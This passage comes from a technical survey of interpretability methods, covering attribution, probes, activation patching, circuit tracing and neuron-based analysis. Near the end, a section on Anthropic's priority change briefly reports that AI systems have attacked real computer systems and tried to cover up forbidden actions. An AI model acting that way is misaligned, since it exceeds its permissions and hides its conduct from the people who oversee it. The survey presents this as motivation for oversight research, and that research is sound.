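The matrix $J_{\mathrm{inp}}$ describes what a word adds to the state and $J_{\mathrm{rec}}$ what happens to the state from one step to the next. After $k$ more words, the first word's effect is $J_{\mathrm{rec}}^{\,k} J_{\mathrm{inp}}\,x_t$. The matrix $J_{\mathrm{rec}}$ has certain directions, its eigenvectors, that it only stretches or shrinks, each by its own factor $\lambda$ per step. An effect along such a direction shrinks to about 37% of its size after

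$$\tau = \frac{1}{\big|\ln|\lambda|\big|}$$

words. For the slowest direction, which runs along the curve, $\tau$ was about 1,000. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so a first word would keep roughly 84% of its effect along this direction to the end. The next two directions had a $\tau$ of about 100, which leaves 17%, and the network forgot everything else faster. Gradients therefore don't have to vanish in an LSTM. They survive along a direction that the network has learned to preserve.

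An attribution map uses the same quantities as the linear rule but combines them into one score per word. The gradient for a word is the product of the word's effect on the state, the changes over all later steps and the final state's effect on the output. A score of zero therefore doesn't show whether the network ignored the word or stored it and then forgot it. The linear rule separates the two cases, and it also predicts the effect that a word not in the review would have had at the same point.

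The linear description has an error of around 10% for a single step, and over a whole review the errors build up so much that it classifies far worse than the LSTM. It also treats sentiment as little more than a count of positive and negative words. A simple classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM, so counting accounts for most of the network's success, but it doesn't explain how the network might handle "not bad". A later study, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), examined this in an artificial task where "extremely" strengthens only the next word and "not" reverses the next four. It also found a line attractor, along with other directions whose effects fade quickly after each of these two words.

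### Two routes through generated text

When a language model writes an answer, each new position reads the stored keys and values of all earlier positions, including those of tokens the model has written itself. A prompt word can influence the answer when attention carries information about it through the hidden states. It can also change which token the model writes early on, and that token can then change the answer.

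Suppose someone asks about the currency used where the Colosseum stands, and the model writes "Italy" and then "euro". To keep the example small, only three tokens come before "euro": the prompt words "Colosseum" and "currency", and the generated word "Italy". An attribution method gives these made-up shares:

| Token to explain | "Colosseum" | "currency" | "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Italy" | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
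| "euro" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The row for "euro" gives "Colosseum" a score of zero because, once the model has generated "Italy", it can produce "euro" without using the landmark. But the model generated "Italy" mainly because of "Colosseum". If the 0.6 assigned to "Italy" is divided among the words that produced it, 0.9 of it goes to "Colosseum" and 0.1 to "currency". "Colosseum" then scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and "currency" scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

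Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turned this calculation into a general method called CAGE. It applies an ordinary attribution method to every generated token, sets negative scores to zero and scales each row to add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these rows, with zeros in the rows for prompt tokens, the total influence along all paths is

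$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The first term contains direct influence, the second contains paths through one generated token, and so on. The sum has finitely many terms because only earlier tokens can influence a token. Attention rollout uses the same idea to follow attention through layers, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses it for models that reason about images.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up the rows of the tokens to be explained and ignoring the scores for generated tokens. They used five attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and scored whole sentences instead of tokens. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured what share of the relevant sentences received roughly equal credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, improving by 40% on average and by 134% at most.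 In tests that deleted the highest-ranked sentences, it did better in every reported comparison, by an average of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two datasets.

The largest improvements came from methods that scored low without CAGE. The 134% gain was a rise from 0.196 to 0.458 on a scale up to 1, whereas Integrated Gradients on the smallest Llama model rose from 0.551 to 0.635 with CAGE. The score is also higher when credit is spread evenly across sentences, which chaining probably tends to do whether or not the model used them equally. The deletion tests are better evidence because they measure the model's response.

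Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that the graph is an abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation. Multiplying shares can give credit for the wrong thing. For example, "currency" may only have led the model to name a country, while "Colosseum" determined which one. Only the choice of country matters for "euro", but the chain still passes part of the credit for "Italy" to "currency". Setting negative scores to zero also hides any prompt word that counted against the answer.

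### Keeping the written tokens fixed

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the whole response at once, including the reasoning. It runs the model with the same response on the original prompt and on a version with the words under study masked by a neutral token. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the masked words. In the example, "Colosseum" gets credit for "Italy" because "Italy" is part of the response being explained. Words that made the response less likely get negative scores.

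DeltaTrace also avoids one cause of vanishing gradients. Like DeepLIFT, it uses the average slope between the two runs instead of the slope at the original input, so words still get credit where an output has levelled off. It passes these average slopes back through attention and through the recurrent memory of hybrid models. In a deletion test on Qwen3-8B, it did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B, it beat its closest competitor, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13.

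However, with the response fixed, the method can't show that the model would have named another country if the prompt had mentioned the Louvre. It measures how much less likely "Italy" becomes, not what would have followed from a different word. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, make a helpful distinction between three levels of causation in written reasoning:

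1. How the internal representation of one step affects that of a later step.
2. How a step affects the range of continuations the model might write, which requires generating new continuations many times.
3. How a step affects the probability of the later steps in one particular text.

This method works at the third level. It removes each sentence of the prompt or the reasoning, one at a time, and records how the probability of every later sentence changes, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of sentences. A high score from one sentence to another shows that the later sentence depends on the earlier one in this text. By design, the method does not cover the first level.

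### Decoding what the model has not written yet

An attention map for "euro" would show which heads read from "Italy", but not why "Italy" was there. A probe at a single position can show that a state already contains information about a later token, but it doesn't show that the model will use that information.

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, showed that a hidden state can contain information about tokens beyond the next one. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J-6B writes "New York City", and they tested whether the state at "in" already contains "York". Their best method copied that state into a run on an unrelated prompt that they had trained to bring out the information. They then appended "New" to the prompt and checked whether the model continued with "York". At the best layers, this predicted the token after next correctly over 48% of the time. A simple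 model that predicts each token from the one before was correct 20.1% of the time, so the appended word can't explain the whole result. Accuracy was 95% where GPT-J was very confident and 26% where it wasn't. The test included only cases where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which may have made the task easier.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that in studies like this, the researcher decides how many tokens ahead to look. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead followed one target, the final answer, through the model's written reasoning. In one task, the model had to work out whether a certain digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. Their probe could decode the answer with more than 90% accuracy right after the model had counted the last digit. One digit earlier, its accuracy was close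 to chance, although the whole list was already in the prompt.

This fits the bit-by-bit algorithm, with the model keeping its running count in the written text. It is also decent evidence that the model had not computed the answer beforehand, at least not in a form the probe could read. But it shows only when the answer appears, not how the model updates the count. Finding that out would require decoding the count after each digit and then changing it. On easier tasks, the probe found hints of the answer near the beginning, which Xu and colleagues attribute to rough pattern matching rather than a plan.

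Rhyme can be used to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. The earlier experiment suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 chose a rhyme word at the line break, before writing the second line. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same behavior in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than one at the next position. They then replaced the states at one position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line took on the new rhyme.

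| Model | States replaced at the last word of line one | States replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma relied on the information at the line break. The other two models still relied on the last word of the first line, even though the probe had found the rhyme in both places. The line break probably contains the rhyme in these models simply because attention copied it there.

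In Gemma, replacing the output of any single attention head at the line break had no measurable effect, so Ma and Rui used attention weights to choose groups of heads. Three heads each put at least 95% of their weight on the last word. Replacing the outputs of all three together did almost nothing, but when the two heads with the next-highest weights were added, 46% of second lines took on the new rhyme. Random groups of heads had no effect. The rates are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts. The attention map helped to find the right heads, but looking only at the three highest weights would have left out heads that were needed to change the rhyme.

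## Interventions and circuits, and their own limits

Replacing the outputs of five heads changed nearly half of Gemma's rhymes but didn't show which later parts of the network use those outputs. Researchers have to intervene on the connections between a network's parts to find out how it turns one state into another. They usually present the result as a circuit, the part of the network they claim carries out a given behaviour.

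### Patching one connection

Every head and feed-forward block reads from the residual stream. Write $y_u$ for the output of part $u$. Leaving out the rescaling, the input of a later part $v$ is

$$x_v = \sum_{u\ \text{before}\ v} y_u$$

To patch the connection from $u$ to $v$, an experimenter replaces $y_u$ in this sum with its value from a run on another prompt. Every other part still receives the original $y_u$. Suppose a head in layer 6 copies "Colosseum" to the last position, where both a feed-forward block in layer 8 and a head in layer 9 could read it. Patching the copying head's output would change what both of them receive, so the experimenter patches only its connection to the feed-forward block to test whether "Rome" depends on that route.

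GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections if each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. An exact test needs a separate run for every connection and every pair of prompts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of methods, found this too slow for the larger models it included.

### Attribution patching

The usual shortcut estimates all the effects at once. Let $m$ be the difference between the logits of two answers, and $y_u'$ the output of $u$ on the other prompt. The estimated effect of patching the connection is

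$$\Delta m \approx (y_u' - y_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

Attribution patching computes these numbers for every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass. Apart from the sign, it is gradient times input applied to activations inside the network, with the activations on the other prompt as the baseline instead of zeros.

Attribution patching has the same weakness as gradient attribution when an output has hit a ceiling. The gradient there is zero, so the method predicts no change. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts, as Integrated Gradients does, reduces this error.

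### Comparing methods for finding circuits

*MIB* stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its tasks uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". To score a circuit $C$, Mueller and colleagues keep its activations and overwrite everything else with activations from a second prompt. They then compute

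$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(N)$ is the result for the whole network and $m(\varnothing)$ the result when they overwrite everything. A circuit that behaves like the whole network has an $f$ of 1. The methods rank connections but don't say how many to keep, so the benchmark computes $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The first three columns below give the average distance of $f$ from 1, so lower is better. The last column comes from a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a known circuit. It gives the probability that a connection in that circuit ranks above one outside it.

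| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Same, gradients averaged between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Exact patching measures the true effect of each connection, yet on Qwen it does far worse than its approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on too few examples. They also point out that the effects of single patches may not predict what happens when many connections change together. In the capped sum from earlier, where either of two inputs is enough for the full output, patching either one alone has no effect, so exact patching would rank both inputs last.

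The version with averaged gradients did best overall, but methods score better on this benchmark when they search with the same kind of replacement it uses for scoring. On GPT-2 small, attribution patching scored 0.03 when it compared each prompt with its partner prompt and 0.29 when it used average activations. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a paper on a competition that used the same benchmark, reports that combining several rankings and filtering out parts with unstable effects also helped.

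Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the ranking through training:

1. Give every part or connection a score of 0.
2. Pick a random number $k$. Let roughly the top $k$ parts keep their original activations, and move the others towards their values on the second prompt.
3. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model keeps its original answer, then return to step 2 with a new $k$.

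Because $k$ varies, a single ranking has to work for circuits of all sizes. The method averaged 5.6 on the benchmark's public leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

These figures are averages of $f$ itself, so a circuit that matched the network at every size would score 1. An average of 5.6 means that the selected circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the whole network does, probably because they leave out parts that work against that answer. Such circuits are useful for finding what promotes an answer, but they aren't faithful copies of the network.

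Arora and colleagues criticise the score too. Very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others, and large circuits dominate the average. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because $f$ must reach 1 once the circuit includes everything. They therefore add a measure that gives small circuits more weight and is based only on whether the model still ranks the original answer higher. On this measure, Integrated Gradients does slightly better than the new method for some types of parts, but the new method does better when training picks small values of $k$ more often.

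The simplest gradient shortcuts score clearly worse on the benchmark than the better methods, mainly because they rank feed-forward blocks differently. But gradients are still useful. Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step computes a gradient times an activation difference, and that its average over many choices of $k$ is a weighted form of Integrated Gradients. Later steps correct the scores according to which other parts the circuit includes. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the result, because the method optimises the ranking directly for the task.

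### A graph from Dallas to Austin

A ranking shows which parts matter but not what they compute. Anthropic tried to show both in two papers published together in March 2025. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model works out "Texas" as an intermediate step.

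The method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail, starts by training a substitute for the feed-forward blocks. The substitute contains 30 million units called features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed output $\hat y^\ell$ of the feed-forward block are

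$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many active features. A feature can contribute to its own layer and to all later ones.

For a single prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. If $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $z_t$ the input of the target feature before the threshold, the contribution is

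$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial a_s}$$

This is gradient times input again. To make it exact, Ameisen and colleagues treat the attention weights and the rescaling factors as constants and block the gradient through the original feed-forward blocks. Everything between two features is then linear, so the contributions to a feature add up to its input. If a "Texas" feature received 3.0 from "Dallas" features, 1.0 from "state" features and −0.5 from the rest, its input would be 3.5. To find which features influence the answer over several steps, they add up the products along all paths, as attention rollout does across layers.

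The full graph is too large to read, so software removes the features with little influence on the answer. The researchers label the remaining ones by looking at texts that activate them, and group those with similar roles. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" features and the capital-naming features then activate features that promote the word "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" without going through the "Texas" features.

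Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real one. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the capital-naming features, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate state, which a score for each input word couldn't have shown.

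### What the graph holds fixed or leaves out

The graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last position, but not why a head read from "Dallas". The interventions usually keep the attention weights fixed too, so they can't show how changing the features would have changed those weights.

For some behaviours, that omission removes the main step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" once and ends with "Aunt". Their graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier word "Sally", but doesn't show that an induction head found the name by looking for what had followed "Aunt". An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it could be divided among pairs of features, one at each position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since added explanations of attention patterns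 to the graphs.

The features also reproduce the feed-forward outputs imperfectly, with an average error for Haiku of 21.7% of the outputs' variation. The graphs represent the missing part as error nodes, which affect later features but are themselves unexplained. In one graph for a smaller, 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to words in the prompt and the other 39% to error nodes. When Haiku refused an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes at the obfuscated words were error nodes.

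Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the real effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after an intervention, the substitute model and the real model changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

The substitute may also take fewer steps than the model. For a prompt about capital cities, paths averaged 2.3 steps in the Anthropic design and 3.7 when every feature wrote to only one layer. Shorter paths make graphs easier to read, but *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows that they can misrepresent the computation. In a small logical network whose real steps were known, the substitute turned a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps. The penalty on active features can encourage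 this. For the Dallas prompt, the swap to California is therefore better evidence of an intermediate step than the graph is.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published examples as successes, not a representative sample.

### Unnatural states and rival circuits

Patching in a value from another prompt has an advantage over using zeros or noise, because the network does produce that value on some text. But the network may never produce it in combination with the other values present after the patch. For example, if a single connection is patched, a head may receive information about the Colosseum from one part of the network and about the Louvre from another.

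The suppression experiments on Haiku go further by setting features to a negative multiple of their original activation, although JumpReLU never produces negative values. This puts the model in a state that the substitute could not represent in an ordinary run. Even if the output changes as predicted, the change may have come through a route that the model doesn't normally use, as in the earlier example of steering along a probe's direction.

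Even perfect interventions can fail to single out one circuit. Suppose two heads each supply enough information to produce "Rome". A circuit with only the first head is completely faithful, and so is an equally small one with only the second. Removing either head from the full network changes nothing, because the other still supplies the information. Either head is sufficient, but neither circuit shows that the other head would also work. Testing the heads separately and together would reveal this, but testing every combination of $n$ parts takes $2^n$ runs, which is over a million for 20 parts.

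Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in a tiny network that computes parity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites that work as evidence that many incompatible circuits can remain even if researchers accept only small, faithful ones. Causal methods are particularly prone to this problem because networks contain redundant routes. Probes and attribution scores more often fail because they test too little about the network to single out one explanation.

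### Findings on untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, but it had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. If a test gives false positives 5% of the time, a thousand tests will produce about 50 of them by chance.

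*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for neural networks with random weights, which can't have learned any task. Saliency maps can still look convincing, and probes can still decode properties of the text. Sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into features much as Anthropic's substitute does with feed-forward blocks, find features that seem meaningful. Researchers have also found circuits in random networks, and causal analyses have appeared to confirm that these networks implement an algorithm.

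The paper also gives its own example, in which a BERT model with random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in the model's hidden states correlate with whether a review is positive, and a probe predicts this better than chance. The paper acknowledges that a standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is a harder problem because it may be real. A random network still passes on information about the words, and words like "superb" indicate sentiment, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

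A causal analysis can succeed even on a random network. In the more flexible versions, researchers search for a function that translates hidden states into the variables of a proposed algorithm, then intervene on those variables. If the function is complicated enough, it can do the computation itself, just as a large probe can learn a task that the network doesn't perform.

The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on explicit rivals to the proposed explanation. Different rivals test different claims:

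| Rival | What a clear difference from it would show |
|---|---|
| Same architecture, all weights random | The finding depends on training |
| Random weights in one block only | It depends on what that block learned |
| Partly trained version of the model | It depends on later training |
| Same model, shuffled labels | The method can't fit arbitrary labels equally well |

Suppose a probe reaches 75% on the trained network, and the same kind of probe reaches between 60% and 68% on 20 random ones. With $B$ random networks, the probability of a trained network coming out on top by chance is

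$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

Here $p$ is 1/21, just under the common 5% threshold. The result to report is the gap of at least 7 percentage points above the random networks, rather than the 25 points above guessing. When the paper applied such a test to probes, some findings disappeared and others became much smaller.

This is a sensible minimum, and it takes little compute because several of the rivals need no retraining. But the paper calls it a low bar. Beating random networks shows that training matters, but it doesn't show that the proposed explanation is better than another account of the trained network. Showing that requires rivals that are specific algorithms predicting different results, as in the study of permutations by Li and colleagues. If several explanations still fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

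### Whether to aim for a full decomposition

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had changed its priorities (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of detail.

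Lindsey's reasons include the need to catch misaligned behaviour in training and in use. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning (Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models), so reading their text reveals less. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. A method such as natural language autoencoders may help with that even if it doesn't trace how the model arrived at a state.

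These arguments are about urgency and don't imply that full decomposition is impossible. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Several studies from 2026 are more optimistic about decomposition because they doubt that it needs a substitute. Researchers had largely given up on explaining single neurons in the feed-forward blocks because many of them respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many neurons. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition, but presents this as a working hypothesis.

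In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a better test, they replaced a neuron's activity with a simulation based on its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

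Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

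Ameisen and colleagues, however, found that their features beat neurons on every measure they tried, including interpretability. But they identified neurons by the texts that activate them, which would make the "John" neuron look incoherent. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. They trace those circuits with gradients too.

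If neurons are good enough units, a graph of them can describe the model itself rather than a substitute that might reach the answer by a different route, and it needs no error nodes for imperfect reconstruction. The graph would still have to explain the attention patterns, and it might not be small. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.
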